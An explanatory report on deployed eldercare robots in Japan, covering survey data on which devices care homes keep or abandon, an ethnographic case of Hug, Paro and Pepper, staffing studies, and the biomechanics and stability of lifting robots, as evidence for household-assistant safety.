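# What deployed eldercare robots show about the safety of general household assistants

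## What are care robots, and why study them before household robots?

Care robots help look after people who are old, ill or disabled, or help the carers who do this work. Care homes in Japan and Europe have used them for about two decades. Most do a single job, such as detecting that a resident is getting out of bed, taking some of the weight when a carer lifts someone, or keeping a resident company. Several companies are now developing general household assistants, robots meant to do many kinds of housework and give personal help in a private home, on request and without a fixed task list. No such robot has a long safety record, but care robots have a long though patchy one, from use among people who are easily hurt.

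Japan's official definition of a care robot is broad and doesn't require a face, a voice or an arm. *Development and Promotion of Nursing-Care Robots* (Kobayashi, 2017), written by a senior officer of the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW), defines a robot as an intelligent mechanical system with sensors that detect information, a control system that decides, and a drive that acts. A care robot is care equipment that uses this technology to help older people stay independent or to lighten the work of carers and families.

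### The main kinds

The most common care robots are monitoring devices, which alert staff when a resident moves, sits up or leaves the bed. For example, Paramount Bed, a Japanese manufacturer, makes Nemuri Scan, a thin panel that lies under the mattress and detects movement, breathing and pulse.

Transfer-assist robots carry part or all of the load when a carer moves a person between bed, wheelchair, toilet or bath. The carer wears some of them, such as the lumbar model of Cyberdyne's HAL, which fastens round the hips and thighs and adds motor force as the wearer straightens up. Others, such as Fuji's Hug, stand on the floor. The resident leans forward onto Hug's padded rest, the machine raises them almost to standing, and the carer turns them towards the wheelchair.

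Communication robots talk to people, play with them or keep them company. Paro is a robot pet in the form of a furry baby seal that moves and cries when someone strokes it. Pepper is a talking humanoid on wheels, about 1.2 metres tall, that can lead a quiz or an exercise session.

The last kind, a mobile robot with an arm, comes closest to a household assistant. Care-O-bot 3, from the Fraunhofer research institute in Stuttgart, has one arm and a tray for drinks. Care homes have little experience with such robots. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current deployments involve limited physical manipulation or none.

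### What Japan counts as a care robot

Since 2012, MHLW and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) have kept a list of priority areas in which they support the development and introduction of devices. METI's *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024) announced the latest revision, which added three areas and took effect in April 2025. The list now has nine areas and sixteen items.

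| Area | Items |
|---|---|
| Transfer | Power-assist device that the carer wears; lifting aid that the carer does not wear |
| Mobility | Outdoor walking aid; indoor aid for walking and standing up; walking aid that the user wears |
| Toileting | Toilet with adjustable position; sensor that predicts or detects excretion; aid for undressing and other steps in the toilet |
| Monitoring and communication | Sensor system for care homes; sensor system for private homes; communication device |
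| Bathing | Aid for the movements and care involved in bathing |
| Care work support | System that collects care records and puts them to use in daily work |
| Functional exercise (new) | System that helps staff assess, plan and carry out training |
| Eating and nutrition (new) | System that supports the tasks around meals and nutrition |
| Dementia (new) | System that supports daily life or individual care for people with reduced cognition |

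The ministries also made an overdue change to the list's title, which now refers to technologies for long-term care instead of robots. Kobayashi's 2017 version had eight items, all of which had to use robotics technology. In the chart in MHLW's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a ministry briefing, only five of the sixteen one-line definitions still mention it: the three walking aids and two of the toilet items. The list now includes care-record software, which moves nothing, while the older definitions, which Aichi Prefecture's *「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」の定義* reproduces, excluded the ordinary sling hoist, which lifts a person clear of the bed. Whether a device is on the list is therefore a poor guide to how much force it can apply to someone's body. Even the three-part definition of a robot is so broad that METI's *我が国のロボット介護機器に関する施策について* (2015) put cars, home appliances and aircraft under it.

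So the claim that a care home "uses robots" can be very misleading. The Japan Times (2024) described coming subsidies for nutrition and dementia-care devices as support for bringing robots into care facilities, and a reader could easily picture a humanoid feeding residents. MHLW's national survey, *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), found that about 90 percent of special nursing homes, the main long-stay type, had at least one of the technologies it asked about, but those technologies included staff intercoms and wearable thermometers. Among residential and overnight services as a whole, 2.9 percent had a communication device.

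The label "care robot" also covers machines with different effects, which an average over all robots would hide. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes with robots used fewer physical restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers. In a research brief on the same work, Lee and colleagues add that mobility robots, which help residents move about, were associated with more falls. It is unclear whether the robots caused those falls, since people who try to walk fall more often than people who stay in bed.

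### A care home's working day

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used 2017 data on 857 Japanese nursing homes. The average long-stay home in the sample had 62 residents, who typically stay for the rest of their lives. Across the whole sample, more than 60 percent of residents were in the two highest of five care levels. At the highest level, a person cannot eat or use the toilet alone. Regulations require one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and most homes employ well above that minimum. But the ratio includes everyone on the payroll, and these staff are split between early, late and night shifts, so each carer on duty looks after many more than three residents.

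Carers' heaviest work comes in the morning, when they wake residents and move each one from bed to wheelchair, to the toilet and to breakfast. Many residents have dementia or legs too weak to stand on. More transfers follow around naps, toilet visits and baths. During each transfer, the resident can slip and the carer's back is under strain. In a ministry survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 14.3 percent of care workers who had left their jobs gave back pain as a reason. With a lifting machine, one carer can sometimes do a transfer that used to take two, and the ministry's 2026 briefing puts the time saved at nine minutes per toilet visit. But a carer working alone has nobody standing by to help if the resident starts to slide.

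At night, a small staff makes rounds. A resident with dementia may forget that their legs can't support them, get up, and fall before anyone arrives. Bed sensors have begun to change this routine. In the ministry's survey, 78 percent of homes with monitoring devices still made scheduled rounds to residents who needed night visits, while 20 percent had stopped and visited rooms individually, for instance when a sensor reacted. The appeal is clear in a country that expects to need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. But in the homes that stopped, the sensor no longer backs up scheduled rounds, and if it fails, there may be nobody checking on the resident.

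### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers and carers mean different things by autonomy. Robot autonomy is how much a robot decides and does without a person directing it. Personal autonomy is a person's ability and right to decide about their own life, including which risks to take.

*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) reviews care robots that use foundation models, the large AI models behind today's chatbots. Developers have mostly added these models to existing robots, such as Pepper, as conversation modules and left the older movement controls largely unchanged. The resulting robots converse quite independently but do little physically. The review found no care robot that continuously perceives its surroundings, works out the state of the person in front of it and carries out new physical actions in real time, which is roughly what a general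 household assistant would have to do.

Personal autonomy depends on who is allowed to refuse. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), researchers asked several groups with a stake in care about a robot that reminds residents of their therapy sessions. All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go, even if the therapy would do them good. The question was harder when safety was at stake. One participant put safety first, thinking of a resident whom staff could not find after a refusal.

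A robot's autonomy does not determine how much autonomy its user has. A bed sensor has almost no autonomy, yet it can bring a carer to the bedside every time a resident sits up, even when the resident doesn't want one. A robotic feeding arm that the user steers with a joystick has no autonomy, but it may let that person eat dinner without help. The carers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) thought the same technology could both increase people's independence and mobility and undermine that independence by making them rely on machines.

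### Some safety vocabulary

A near miss is an event that could have caused injury but did not, such as when a carer catches a resident who is sliding off a lift. Japanese care homes call these events *hiyari-hatto*, which roughly means the shiver and the start that follow them. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they can reveal a hazard before it hurts someone, but they are recorded only if a witness writes them down.

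A safe state is one that a machine can enter after a fault and stay in without harming anyone. A small cleaning robot can usually just stop, but a floor-standing lift may be holding a person off the bed when the power fails. Letting go would drop them and simply stopping would leave them hanging, so the lift has to hold their weight and let the carer lower them by hand.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system detecting faults and responding correctly. Padding on a metal edge protects people without a control system. A lift that detects an overload and stops its motor protects them only if the sensor, the software and the brake all work, so its designers have to plan for the failure of each. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, relies on both kinds of protection.

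A silent failure is one that nobody is told about, such as the night sensor being off while staff believe it is on. A lift that stops halfway is not a silent failure, because staff can't overlook it.

### Care homes as a precedent

Care robots have worked with care-home residents who have weak legs, thin skin, poor hearing and failing memory, and a household assistant for older people will need to help people with the same conditions. Transfer aids have also put powered machinery in direct contact with people's bodies day after day, which a laboratory trial with healthy volunteers cannot reproduce. Japan's central government began funding care-robot purchases in 2015, long enough ago for devices to wear out, staff to lose interest in them and rare accidents to happen.

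Care homes also share physical features with private homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues class both as "extreme" environments for robots, with clutter, walking aids, changing light and users who have little experience of digital devices. Japanese policy already treats the two settings as connected. In their 2024 revision, *ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野の改訂について*, MHLW and METI ask for technology that works in people's own homes as well as in residential services.

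However, a care home gives a robot support that a private home may lack. Staff are usually on site, with set rounds and a known person to call. Rooms share the same layout, and someone on the premises can often reset or move a device. A private home may have long gaps between visits, no technical help and a unique floor plan, according to the same comparison by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. The Japanese ministry's staffing rules also rely on safeguards that an older person living alone with a robot does not have. The ministry lets some residential facilities run with 0.9 carers per three residents instead of one if they use several technologies, but only after a trial of at least three months under the normal staffing rule. The facility must also check its devices regularly for faults, train its staff, keep people on call for emergencies and still visit the residents who need it.

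Care robots also have narrow tasks and selected users. A lifting machine is used only for lifting, and a carer decides whom it may lift. In this decision, called a suitability check, the carer assesses whether the device is safe for a particular person, and the check is repeated when that person's condition changes. But a household assistant would take requests from anyone in the room, including a visitor, a child or a resident whose balance has recently worsened.

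These differences bias the evidence in opposite directions. Trained staff make a machine look safer than it would be alone with its user, while frail residents make it look more dangerous than it would be among healthy adults. There is no good way to calculate the net effect. It seems reasonable, though, to give failures in care homes more weight than successes. If a device fails at the one task it was designed for, in a standard room with trained carers present, a similar device will probably fail in a private home too. If it succeeds, the carers may be the reason. This inference doesn't hold if a newer machine has removed the cause of the failure, or if the cause lay in the institution, such as staff ignoring an alarm because many others were ringing.

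## Which robots have care homes kept, and why were others put away?

Japanese care homes have kept nearly all of their monitoring devices and bathing machines, but they have abandoned lifting aids and talking robots far more often. The best evidence comes from MHLW's national survey. Between September and November 2025, the ministry contacted 19,606 care services of all kinds, and 6,875 (35.1 percent) replied.

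The table's adoption column counts residential and overnight services that had ever brought in a device, including those that no longer use it. The next column covers all adopters, including day centres and home-visit services.

| Device | Residential services that had brought it in | Adopters that had stopped using it | Median price per device | Most common reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
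| Monitoring device | 47.2% | 1.8% | 150,000 yen | The residents it was for had gone |
| Bathing aid | 26.2% | 2.7% | 2,670,000 yen | The residents it was for had gone |
| Transfer aid | 15.8% | 18.7% | 474,000 yen | Less effect than expected |
| Mobility aid | 4.4% | 11.8% | 500,000 yen | The residents it was for had gone |
| Communication robot | 2.9% | 18.8% | 250,000 yen | Less effect than expected |
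| Toileting aid | 2.2% | 12.8% | 330,000 yen | Less effect than expected |

Age doesn't explain why services were more likely to keep sensors than transfer aids, since they had brought in both in about 2020 on average. Communication robots were more than a year newer, yet services had already dropped them at the same rate as transfer aids. Bathing aids dated from about 2016 on average, and almost every service that had one still used it.

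The reasons matter as much as the rates. When a resident dies or moves away and the equipment goes into a cupboard, nothing has gone wrong with the equipment. But services that abandoned transfer aids or communication robots mostly said that the device hadn't done what they hoped. Among all adopters of communication robots, 11.5 percent had seen no benefit of any kind, compared with 1.2 percent for monitoring devices. (The ministry's own commentary puts this share below a tenth for every device, which its table contradicts.)

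Some homes that still count as users also have machines they aren't using. MHLW's full report has detailed answers from 126 services about the transfer or mobility aid they used most. Thirty of these services had left at least one machine unused in the past week. Eighteen of the 30 no longer had the residents it was meant for, which can happen within a month when a lifting aid suits only a few residents. Four had not repaired a broken machine.

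### What the categories contain

The transfer figures include many devices that are not robots. Of the 903 services with a transfer aid, 61.2 percent had a hoist with a sling, an old and often simple machine. Another 21.3 percent had assist suits, but most of the suits had no power source, and only 45 services had one with a motor. The survey doesn't separate these devices when it counts the services that stopped using them, so the 18.7 percent who stopped may have given up an elastic corset, a hoist or a machine like Hug.

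Machines that move around by themselves are rarer still. Among all 6,875 replies, 43 services (0.6 percent) had a meal-delivery robot and 235 (3.4 percent) had a commercial cleaning robot. More services (8.4 percent) used generative AI tools for jobs such as writing up minutes.

Monitoring devices, by contrast, are spreading fast. In fiscal 2022, 30.0 percent of residential services had them. But only 32.9 percent of adopters could monitor every user individually, while 52.1 percent could monitor some of them.

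### Limits of the sample

The ministry picked services at random within each type, then added services that claim extra fees for using technology. The adoption rates exclude the added services, but the figures on stopping include them. This makes the stopping rate for sensors look lower than it should, because some of the fees depend on having sensors, and a home that switched them off could lose income.

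The effect has an upper limit, however. Of the 2,769 services with monitoring devices, 1,267 came from the random stage. Even if all 49 that had stopped using them belonged to that stage, the share would be 3.9 percent, still well below the rate for transfer aids.

The mix of services that replied also distorts the adoption rates. Dementia group homes make up about a quarter of Japan's residential and overnight services but only 7 percent of the replies, and the ministry did not weight the results. Group homes are small and own less technology. Weighting each type of service by its actual number would lower the share with at least one technology from about 76 to about 73 percent, so the distortion looks minor, at least for technology as a whole.

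Nonresponse is harder to correct for. To take part, a service had to log in to a website, download a spreadsheet, fill it in and upload it. Services whose staff dislike computers were probably less likely to respond, and they probably also own fewer sensors. The true adoption rates may well be lower than the published ones.

### A survey with different numbers

The Care Work Foundation's latest annual survey of Japanese care employers covers 8,955 establishments as of 1 October 2025. *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), an article on the French news site Actu Alt Plus, reports the results. In residential care, 66.7 percent of establishments used a bed sensor daily and 9.1 percent used a transfer aid. Across all types of service, 1.0 percent used a robot that converses with residents.

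The two surveys' figures for transfer aids are easy to reconcile, because the ministry asked who had ever brought in a device and the foundation's figure is for daily use. If we exclude from the ministry's 15.8 percent the fifth or so of adopters that didn't report current use, and then those that don't use the device nearly every day, about 10 percent remain, close to the foundation's 9.1 percent. This calculation is rough because it uses the daily-use rate from the 126 services above, some of which were describing mobility aids.

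This explanation doesn't work for sensors. Daily use should be lower than ownership, yet the foundation's figure is almost 20 points higher than the ministry's. Timing can't explain the gap either. A likelier reason is that the two surveys group services differently. The ministry's residential category includes small group homes and services that combine day visits with overnight stays, and sensors would be more common in a survey with more large nursing homes in this category. Respondents may also have counted simple pressure mats as bed sensors in one survey but not the other. In both surveys, sensors were far more common than lifting aids, and lifting aids were more common than conversation robots.

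No European country seems to have a comparable national count. The ranking of devices therefore reflects Japan, with its own fees and subsidies, and might differ in Europe.

### Prices and subsidies

Japan's purchase subsidies are larger for heavy machines. According to Actu Alt Plus, regional funds pay up to 1 million yen for a transfer or bathing robot and up to 300,000 yen for other devices. The state also helps fund development, with up to 100 million yen a year per project from AMED, the medical research agency, and up to 20 million from NEDO, the industrial technology agency. These priorities seem reasonable in principle, given the strain on carers' backs.

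Care homes nevertheless spent most on sensors. Each sensor is cheap, but services that have them own 30 on average. In MHLW's survey, average spending was 6.9 million yen on monitoring devices and 1.7 million yen on transfer aids. These averages leave out rented devices, and about a third of respondents gave no figure. Even so, they make it unlikely that cost alone keeps homes from buying lifting machines.

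Price doesn't predict abandonment either. Bathing aids cost by far the most, yet homes keep them. The median communication robot costs about half as much as the median transfer aid, but homes drop both at the same rate. Running costs could matter more, since the median running cost of a transfer aid was six times that of a sensor, but more than half of the adopters of each device left the question about running costs blank.

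Subsidies influence what homes buy. Of the services that had introduced any technology since April 2023, 69.0 percent had applied for a subsidy, and 86 percent of those applicants received all or part of the money. Among users of monitoring devices, 40.4 percent said a subsidy had prompted the purchase.

Care homes receive a purchase subsidy once, but they can receive fee supplements for using technology every month. In August 2025, 31.9 percent of special nursing homes claimed the lower of two productivity supplements, and only 2.8 percent claimed the higher one. When the ministry asked services on the lower supplement why they hadn't moved up, the most common answer, from 61.6 percent, was that they would struggle to provide monitoring devices for every resident. The list of answers included no comparable obstacle involving lifting machines. Homes may therefore have kept monitoring devices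 partly because the payment system keeps rewarding their use after the purchase.

The ministry asked 1,292 services why they had bought nothing, and each could give several reasons. The most common was the purchase cost, cited by 67.9 percent, followed by running costs, cited by 48.8 percent. The need to train staff and change working methods was a reason for 36.1 percent, and 27.9 percent thought that no available technology suited their work in practice. Only 15.6 percent worried about the safety of users or staff.

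The answer "too expensive" probably often meant that a device wasn't worth the price. Two-thirds of these services had never applied for a subsidy. When the ministry asked why not, about half said there was no device they wanted, while 11.0 percent said the subsidy was too small.

The low figure for safety worries does not prove that the devices are safe. Many of the services without technology are day centres or visiting services with little reason to think about lifting machines. Safety worries were even rarer among users, at 8.7 percent for monitoring devices and 5.6 percent in the small group with transfer or mobility aids. Experience may have reassured these users, but worried people may also have avoided buying a device or got rid of one.

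### Hug, Paro and Pepper in one care home

The anthropologist James Wright saw a machine that takes weight off carers' backs have "less effect than expected" in a Japanese care home. Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, interviewing robot developers and spending time in the mid-sized home, which has the pseudonym Sakura. The home tried out the lifting machine Hug, the robot seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. Wright gives a full account in the book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) and a shorter one in an MIT Technology Review article from the same year.

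Hug was supposed to make transfers easier, but carers had to move the robot before they could move a resident. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a roboticist's review of the book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that Hug was too large for some rooms and corridors and could block traffic in the home. It also failed to allow for the variety of residents' bodies. According to Wright's article, only a few residents could be lifted comfortably with it, and staff gave up on it after a few days.

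The carers also used transfers to joke and gossip with residents, and the machine got in the way. A smaller base would not have fixed this. Some felt that the machine was disrespectful to the residents and devalued the carers' skill.

Staff used Pepper to lead the afternoon recreation session. A carer started it up and wheeled it to the front of the room, where it played music and demonstrated upper-body exercises. The residents didn't follow along unless a carer stood next to the robot, copied its movements and repeated its instructions. So the session still needed a carer, who also had to look after the robot. Pepper also had only a small set of songs and routines. Boredom set in after a few weeks, and the staff used it less and less.

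Paro, the robot seal, was meant to comfort residents and give them something to respond to, and it was the most popular of the three. Staff still had to supervise its use. One resident kept trying to pull off its fur. Another, whom Wright calls Ito, had dementia and grew very attached to it. She wanted Paro with her at meals, took it to her room to be alone with it, and spoke to people less. Some staff thought Paro was good for her. Others feared that it was making her withdraw into her own world and worsening her dementia.

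None of the robots saved labour at Sakura. Staff had to fetch, start and clean them, explain them to residents, supervise them and put them away. The home eventually returned them.

This is one home, and the machines date from the 2010s, but MHLW's survey contains signs of the same trouble elsewhere. Of the 126 services still using a transfer or mobility aid, 38.1 percent complained about the work of storing, preparing and maintaining it, and 31.7 percent said it took time to fit. But over 90 percent said the device had reduced the physical strain on staff, and 80 percent said one carer could now manage a task alone. Services that had already given up didn't answer these questions, so the figures describe only those that kept using the aid. They do show that Sakura's experience was not inevitable. Only trials can settle whether the aids make transfers safer, rather than just less tiring.

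Homes may keep sensors and bathing machines because they add few steps to the carer's day. A sensor under the mattress needs nothing from the carer until it raises an alert, and a bathing machine generally stays in the bathroom, where residents have to go anyway. Hug, Paro and Pepper each added steps before they could remove any. This explanation is inferred from one home and a set of survey averages, and the fees described above could instead explain why homes keep the sensors. If it is right, a household assistant that moves itself would avoid one of Hug's problems, but it would still need room to move and perhaps someone to watch it.

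Devices that need little attention are easy to keep, but staff can forget about them, so a fault that gives no warning can last. Only 35.4 percent of services with monitoring devices checked them for faults on a regular schedule. Another 49.6 percent checked now and then, and 12.5 percent did not check at all.

### Who decides that a robot has failed?

Hundt agrees with most of Wright's conclusions but objects that the book explains in detail what carers think while describing only superficially how residents behave. Nearly everyone in a care home is disabled, and disability researchers have long insisted that disabled people should have a say in work about them.

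Wright reports that Ito, the main example, withdrew with Paro and that this troubled some of the staff. Hundt asks whether she had good reasons. A communal room can be loud and bright, which some people with dementia find exhausting. Holding the soft seal may have calmed her and given her an acceptable excuse to leave. Hundt adds that many autistic people live in care homes without a diagnosis, and that intense interests and time alone can help them cope. If something like this was true of Ito, taking Paro away and pressing her to socialise would have removed a source of relief and overridden her choice.

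Hundt never met Ito and concedes that the suggestions may not apply to any particular resident in the book, so they can't show that Paro helped her. But the criticism is still reasonable, because the staff were also guessing when they feared that Paro was worsening her dementia. Nobody seems to have tested either idea, for example by comparing Ito's mood on days with and without the seal, or by asking her.

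The survey can also easily miss whether residents liked a robot, because its replies come from the services. "Less effect than expected" therefore means less effect than staff or managers expected. The survey rarely records refusals by residents. Among 406 services that had left monitoring devices idle, ten gave a refusal by the resident or family as a reason. Few residents may object to sensors, or few may get the chance. In a private home, by contrast, the person who lives with the robot may also decide whether to switch it off.

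Hundt also notes that a robotics researcher might say care robots may just need more time, since computer vision took decades to become useful and mass production cut costs along the way. Hundt accepts that better motors, batteries and software could remove some of Wright's complaints but warns against using hypothetical machines to excuse the flaws of real ones. Some of what carers do is also hard to specify, such as noticing a slight change in how a resident reacts, which can be the earliest warning of a serious illness. Anyone who hands over a task to a robot should ask what the carer used to notice while doing it.

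### Do homes with robots keep more staff?

In two studies across many homes, the economists Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that robots were associated with less burden on staff and better retention, the opposite of what Sakura's experience might suggest. The studies used different methods, and neither was specifically about robots like Sakura's.

Homes that buy robots may be richer, better run or more desperate for staff than homes that don't, so Eggleston and colleagues could not isolate the effect of robots by simply comparing the two groups in the 2017 data on 857 nursing homes. They instead used differences in how much prefectures subsidised robots, because a generous subsidy made a home more likely to have one for reasons unrelated to its own management. They found that robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to retain staff.

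This is stronger evidence of causation than a plain correlation, but it depends on the assumption that a prefecture's generosity affects staffing only through robots. If generous prefectures also spent more on recruiting or training carers, or subsidised robots because their labour shortage was unusually bad, the estimate would be biased. The data also cover only one year, when homes had had little time to abandon any robots.

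Lee and colleagues (2025, *Labour Economics*) followed care homes over time, so they could compare each home with its own past. Employment and retention rose along with robot adoption, and the association was strongest for care workers on non-regular contracts and for monitoring robots. This comparison removes fixed differences between homes, such as location, but not changes that coincide with the robot's arrival, such as a new manager who buys sensors and also treats the staff better. The fall in restraints and pressure ulcers reported in the same study has the same weakness.

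In the Care Work Foundation's survey for fiscal 2023, workers named better relationships at work as the biggest factor in staying, and so did employers whose turnover was falling. A manager who improves relationships and also buys sensors would produce the pattern that Lee and colleagues found even if the sensors did nothing for retention.

MHLW's figures don't settle the question either. Services on the higher productivity supplement reported 3.96 hours of overtime per worker a month and those on the lower one 4.78, compared with the ministry's sector-wide figure of 6.80. But well-organised services are more likely to qualify for the supplement, so they may have had less overtime already. When the ministry asked supplement holders what had improved, 61.2 percent named less strain on staff, while only 12.4 percent said that fewer people were leaving.

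The economists' results and Wright's account can both be true. Monitoring devices dominate Japanese adoption, so average results for "robots" reflect those devices more than Hug or Pepper. A home could gain from bed sensors and still be right to send back its lifting machine. The studies count against the common fear that robots will replace carers. So far homes with robots seem to have employed more people, and in the ministry's survey only 3.3 percent of services with monitoring devices had cut their night staff as part of changing their rounds.

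### Beyond the care home

Few services that visit people at home use these devices. In the randomly sampled part of MHLW's survey, 3.1 percent of visiting services had monitoring devices and 2.4 percent had transfer aids. The rates are low partly because some devices don't suit short visits. A nurse who comes for an hour, for example, doesn't need a night sensor. The figures also exclude devices that families buy or rent themselves.

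Many of the obstacles to using technology in homes would also apply to any robot. The ministry asked 1,664 services that work in users' homes what made technology difficult to use there. Nearly 60 percent said homes lacked an internet connection the devices could use, and 41.6 percent said the home itself was unsuitable. About 31 percent found it hard to get users or families to agree. Fewer, 15.1 percent, cited the risk of near misses and accidents, but hardly any of these services had yet put a machine in a home, so few could judge that risk from experience.

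## Do lifting robots make moving a person safer?

Lifting robots can substantially reduce the load on a carer's back, and several trials have measured by how much. There is much less evidence that they protect the resident. The Japan Research Institute (2025), in *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査*, a review for the funding agency AMED, found no study that tested whether transfer aids reduce falls from the devices. The case for residents' safety therefore rests on mechanics, very small trials and how carers use the machines.

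### What can go wrong in a transfer

A resident who can sit but barely stand needs help to move from a wheelchair to the toilet. In the usual Japanese technique, a single carer faces the resident, braces the resident's knees, lifts them by the trunk, turns them and sits them down, and each step has its own dangers.

| Step | Danger to the resident | Danger to the carer |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The wheelchair rolls, or a foot catches on the footrest | Bending and reaching in a small space |
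| Contact | Hands, a pad or a sling press on thin skin or a stiff shoulder | Leaning over to lift legs or place a sling |
| Load | The knees give way | The weight in the carer's arms suddenly jumps |
| Turn | The feet stay put while the body twists, and the resident falls | Twisting under load |
| Lower | The resident lands hard or misses the seat | Bending with the weight far from the body |
| Release | The resident slides or tips once the support goes | Reaching behind the resident to free a strap or clothing |

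*Hip Lift Transfer Assistive System for Reducing Burden on Caregiver's Waist* (Wu and Shino, 2021) reports on visits to nine special nursing homes in Tokyo, where many carers called the turn between wheelchair and toilet dangerous. The toilet rooms in daily use were about a metre wide and a wheelchair can be 70 centimetres wide, so one carer had to manage alone.

In the laboratory, four care professionals lifted two students who pretended to have no strength. The load on the lower spine exceeded 3,400 newtons (N) for every carer, both when standing the student up and when sitting them down. NIOSH, the US occupational safety institute, set this widely used limit for spinal compression. In one recorded lift, the force on the carer's arms and spine rose as the student's knees buckled after about two seconds.

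Wu and Shino then added a frame that held the knees straight. The peak load while standing the student up fell by about 500 N for two carers and 2,500 N for a third, but rose for the fourth. The carers also noticed that with a mechanical brace they may not feel when a resident's legs are about to fail, as they can when they brace the resident's knees with their own.

### The load on the carer's spine

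Spinal loads are so high because the back muscles have a very short lever. Suppose a carer holds 300 N of the resident's weight, about 30 kilograms, 0.45 metres in front of the lower spine. The carer's own upper body weighs 350 N, and because the carer is leaning, its centre is 0.25 metres in front. Together they tip the carer forward with a moment of:

300 × 0.45 + 350 × 0.25 = 222.5 newton-metres (N·m)

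The back muscles pull about 5 centimetres behind the centre of the spine, so they need a force of 222.5 ÷ 0.05 = 4,450 N to balance the moment of 222.5 N·m. That force squeezes the discs between the vertebrae and is well over the limit, even without counting the weight that presses straight down the spine.

The same sum gives a rough idea of what a machine can change. All the inputs are assumed values.

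| Situation | Moment on the back muscles | Muscle force |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting by hand | 222.5 N·m | 4,450 N |
| The resident's knees give way and the arm load rises to 500 N | 312.5 N·m | 6,250 N |
| A worn aid supplies 60 N·m | 162.5 N·m | 3,250 N |
| A lifting machine cuts the arm load to 120 N | 141.5 N·m | 2,830 N |
| A machine carries the whole resident, but the carer still leans | 87.5 N·m | 1,750 N |

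Leaning over with empty hands uses about half of the limit, so a machine that makes carers stoop to fit a sling loses part of its benefit. Twisting adds slightly more compression than bending does. In the formula that Wu and Shino used, each newton-metre of twisting adds 23 N, while each newton-metre of forward bending adds 20 N, which matches the 5-centimetre lever above.

The reduction from 300 N to 120 N is realistic, at least for one person. Wu and Shino built a seat that raises the resident's hips, and it cut one professional carer's peak arm load by 180 N, to about 120 N. But the carer's spinal load fell less than the simple sum predicts, to about 3,400 N, because the carer started pulling before the seat began to lift and had already taken on a load that the seat could do little to reduce.

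### Four ways to share the load

Worn aids such as the Muscle Suit and HAL help the carer straighten up. The Muscle Suit, made by Innophys, uses air-filled artificial muscles, while HAL responds to electrical signals from the wearer's body. With either device, the carer's arms still hold the resident's weight, and only the carer can catch a resident who slips. A worn aid might help residents indirectly, because a less tired carer may handle them better, but it removes none of the dangers listed for residents in the first table.

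Standing aids such as Hug carry weight through a padded rest and a frame down to the floor. This takes most of the load off the carer and puts it on the resident's chest and armpits. In *Motion Analysis and Tactile-Based Impedance Control of the Chest Holder* (2021), Liu, Yin and colleagues tested their own robot, which works on the same principle. When it followed a fixed movement, most of the ten healthy volunteers disliked being carried because their armpits hurt. The researchers then put air-filled pressure sensors on the chest rest and had the controller tilt the rest whenever the pressure differed from a value chosen for that person. This shifted weight from the armpits to the chest, and most of the volunteers found it comfortable.

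The volunteers could say where it hurt, and the researchers set the preferred pressure for each of them in advance. Someone with advanced dementia may not be able to say where it hurts. Many residents also have stiff joints. Wu and Shino cite ministry figures showing that 81 percent of residents had stiffness in at least one joint and 35 percent had it in the shoulder. They warn that pressing on an affected limb could worsen the stiffness or break a bone. A suitability check for a standing aid therefore has to cover the shoulders and chest as well as the legs.

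Panasonic's Resyone is a bed that avoids lifting. Half of it separates and becomes an electric wheelchair at the press of a switch, so the carer only has to slide the resident sideways onto the right half. This removes the two most worrying steps, suspending the resident in the air and having them turn on weak legs. But the bed has moving parts that come together beside a person lying down, and its robotic technology is in the safety system that controls joining and separating. Each resident also needs their own unit, whereas a whole ward can share a standing aid.

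The two-armed prototypes RIBA and Robear were meant to lift a person as a strong carer would, by sliding padded arms underneath them. RIKEN, a Japanese state-backed research institute, developed them with a maker of rubber products. In principle, this design suits the weakest residents, who can neither stand nor lean on a rest, but it also means that the robot's arms carry the person's entire weight.

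### Why RIBA and Robear never reached care homes

The first RIBA, in 2009, could lift 61 kilograms, and RIKEN expected robots like it to reach the market soon. Its successor could lift 80 kilograms from floor level, according to RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011). RIKEN introduced Robear in February 2015 and acknowledged in its press release, *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015), that care facilities had not yet deployed any robot for this kind of lifting.

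News reports from the launch differ on whether Robear was meant to be sold. In the AFP story *Japan's Robear* (2015), the project's leader, Toshiharu Mukai, hoped to commercialise the robot in the "not-too distant future". *Japan’s teddy bear nurse robot gets a softer touch* (TechCentral.ie, 2015) reported that RIKEN was not aiming to sell it, and that Mukai thought care homes needed simpler and cheaper robots with two or three motors. The joint research centre closed at the end of March, five weeks after the launch. Mukai moved to Meijo University and RIKEN's work on the robot ended.

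RIKEN's notice gives no reason for the closure, but the design had problems that more funding alone might not have solved. Liu and colleagues judged two-armed robots impractical because they are expensive and complicated to operate. Robear also needed a person to control it, so a carer would still have had to be in the room.

Lifting a person can also tip the robot over. An 80-kilogram person held half a metre beyond the edge of a robot's base exerts a tipping moment of about 390 N·m. Robear weighed 140 kilograms, so its centre of mass would have to be almost 30 centimetres behind that edge to balance the load. RIBA-II had dealt with this partly by being heavier, at 230 kilograms. Robear had a small base with legs that extended for a lift and retracted to pass through doorways. It was therefore stable only with the legs extended, which required floor space that bedrooms and toilets often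 lack.

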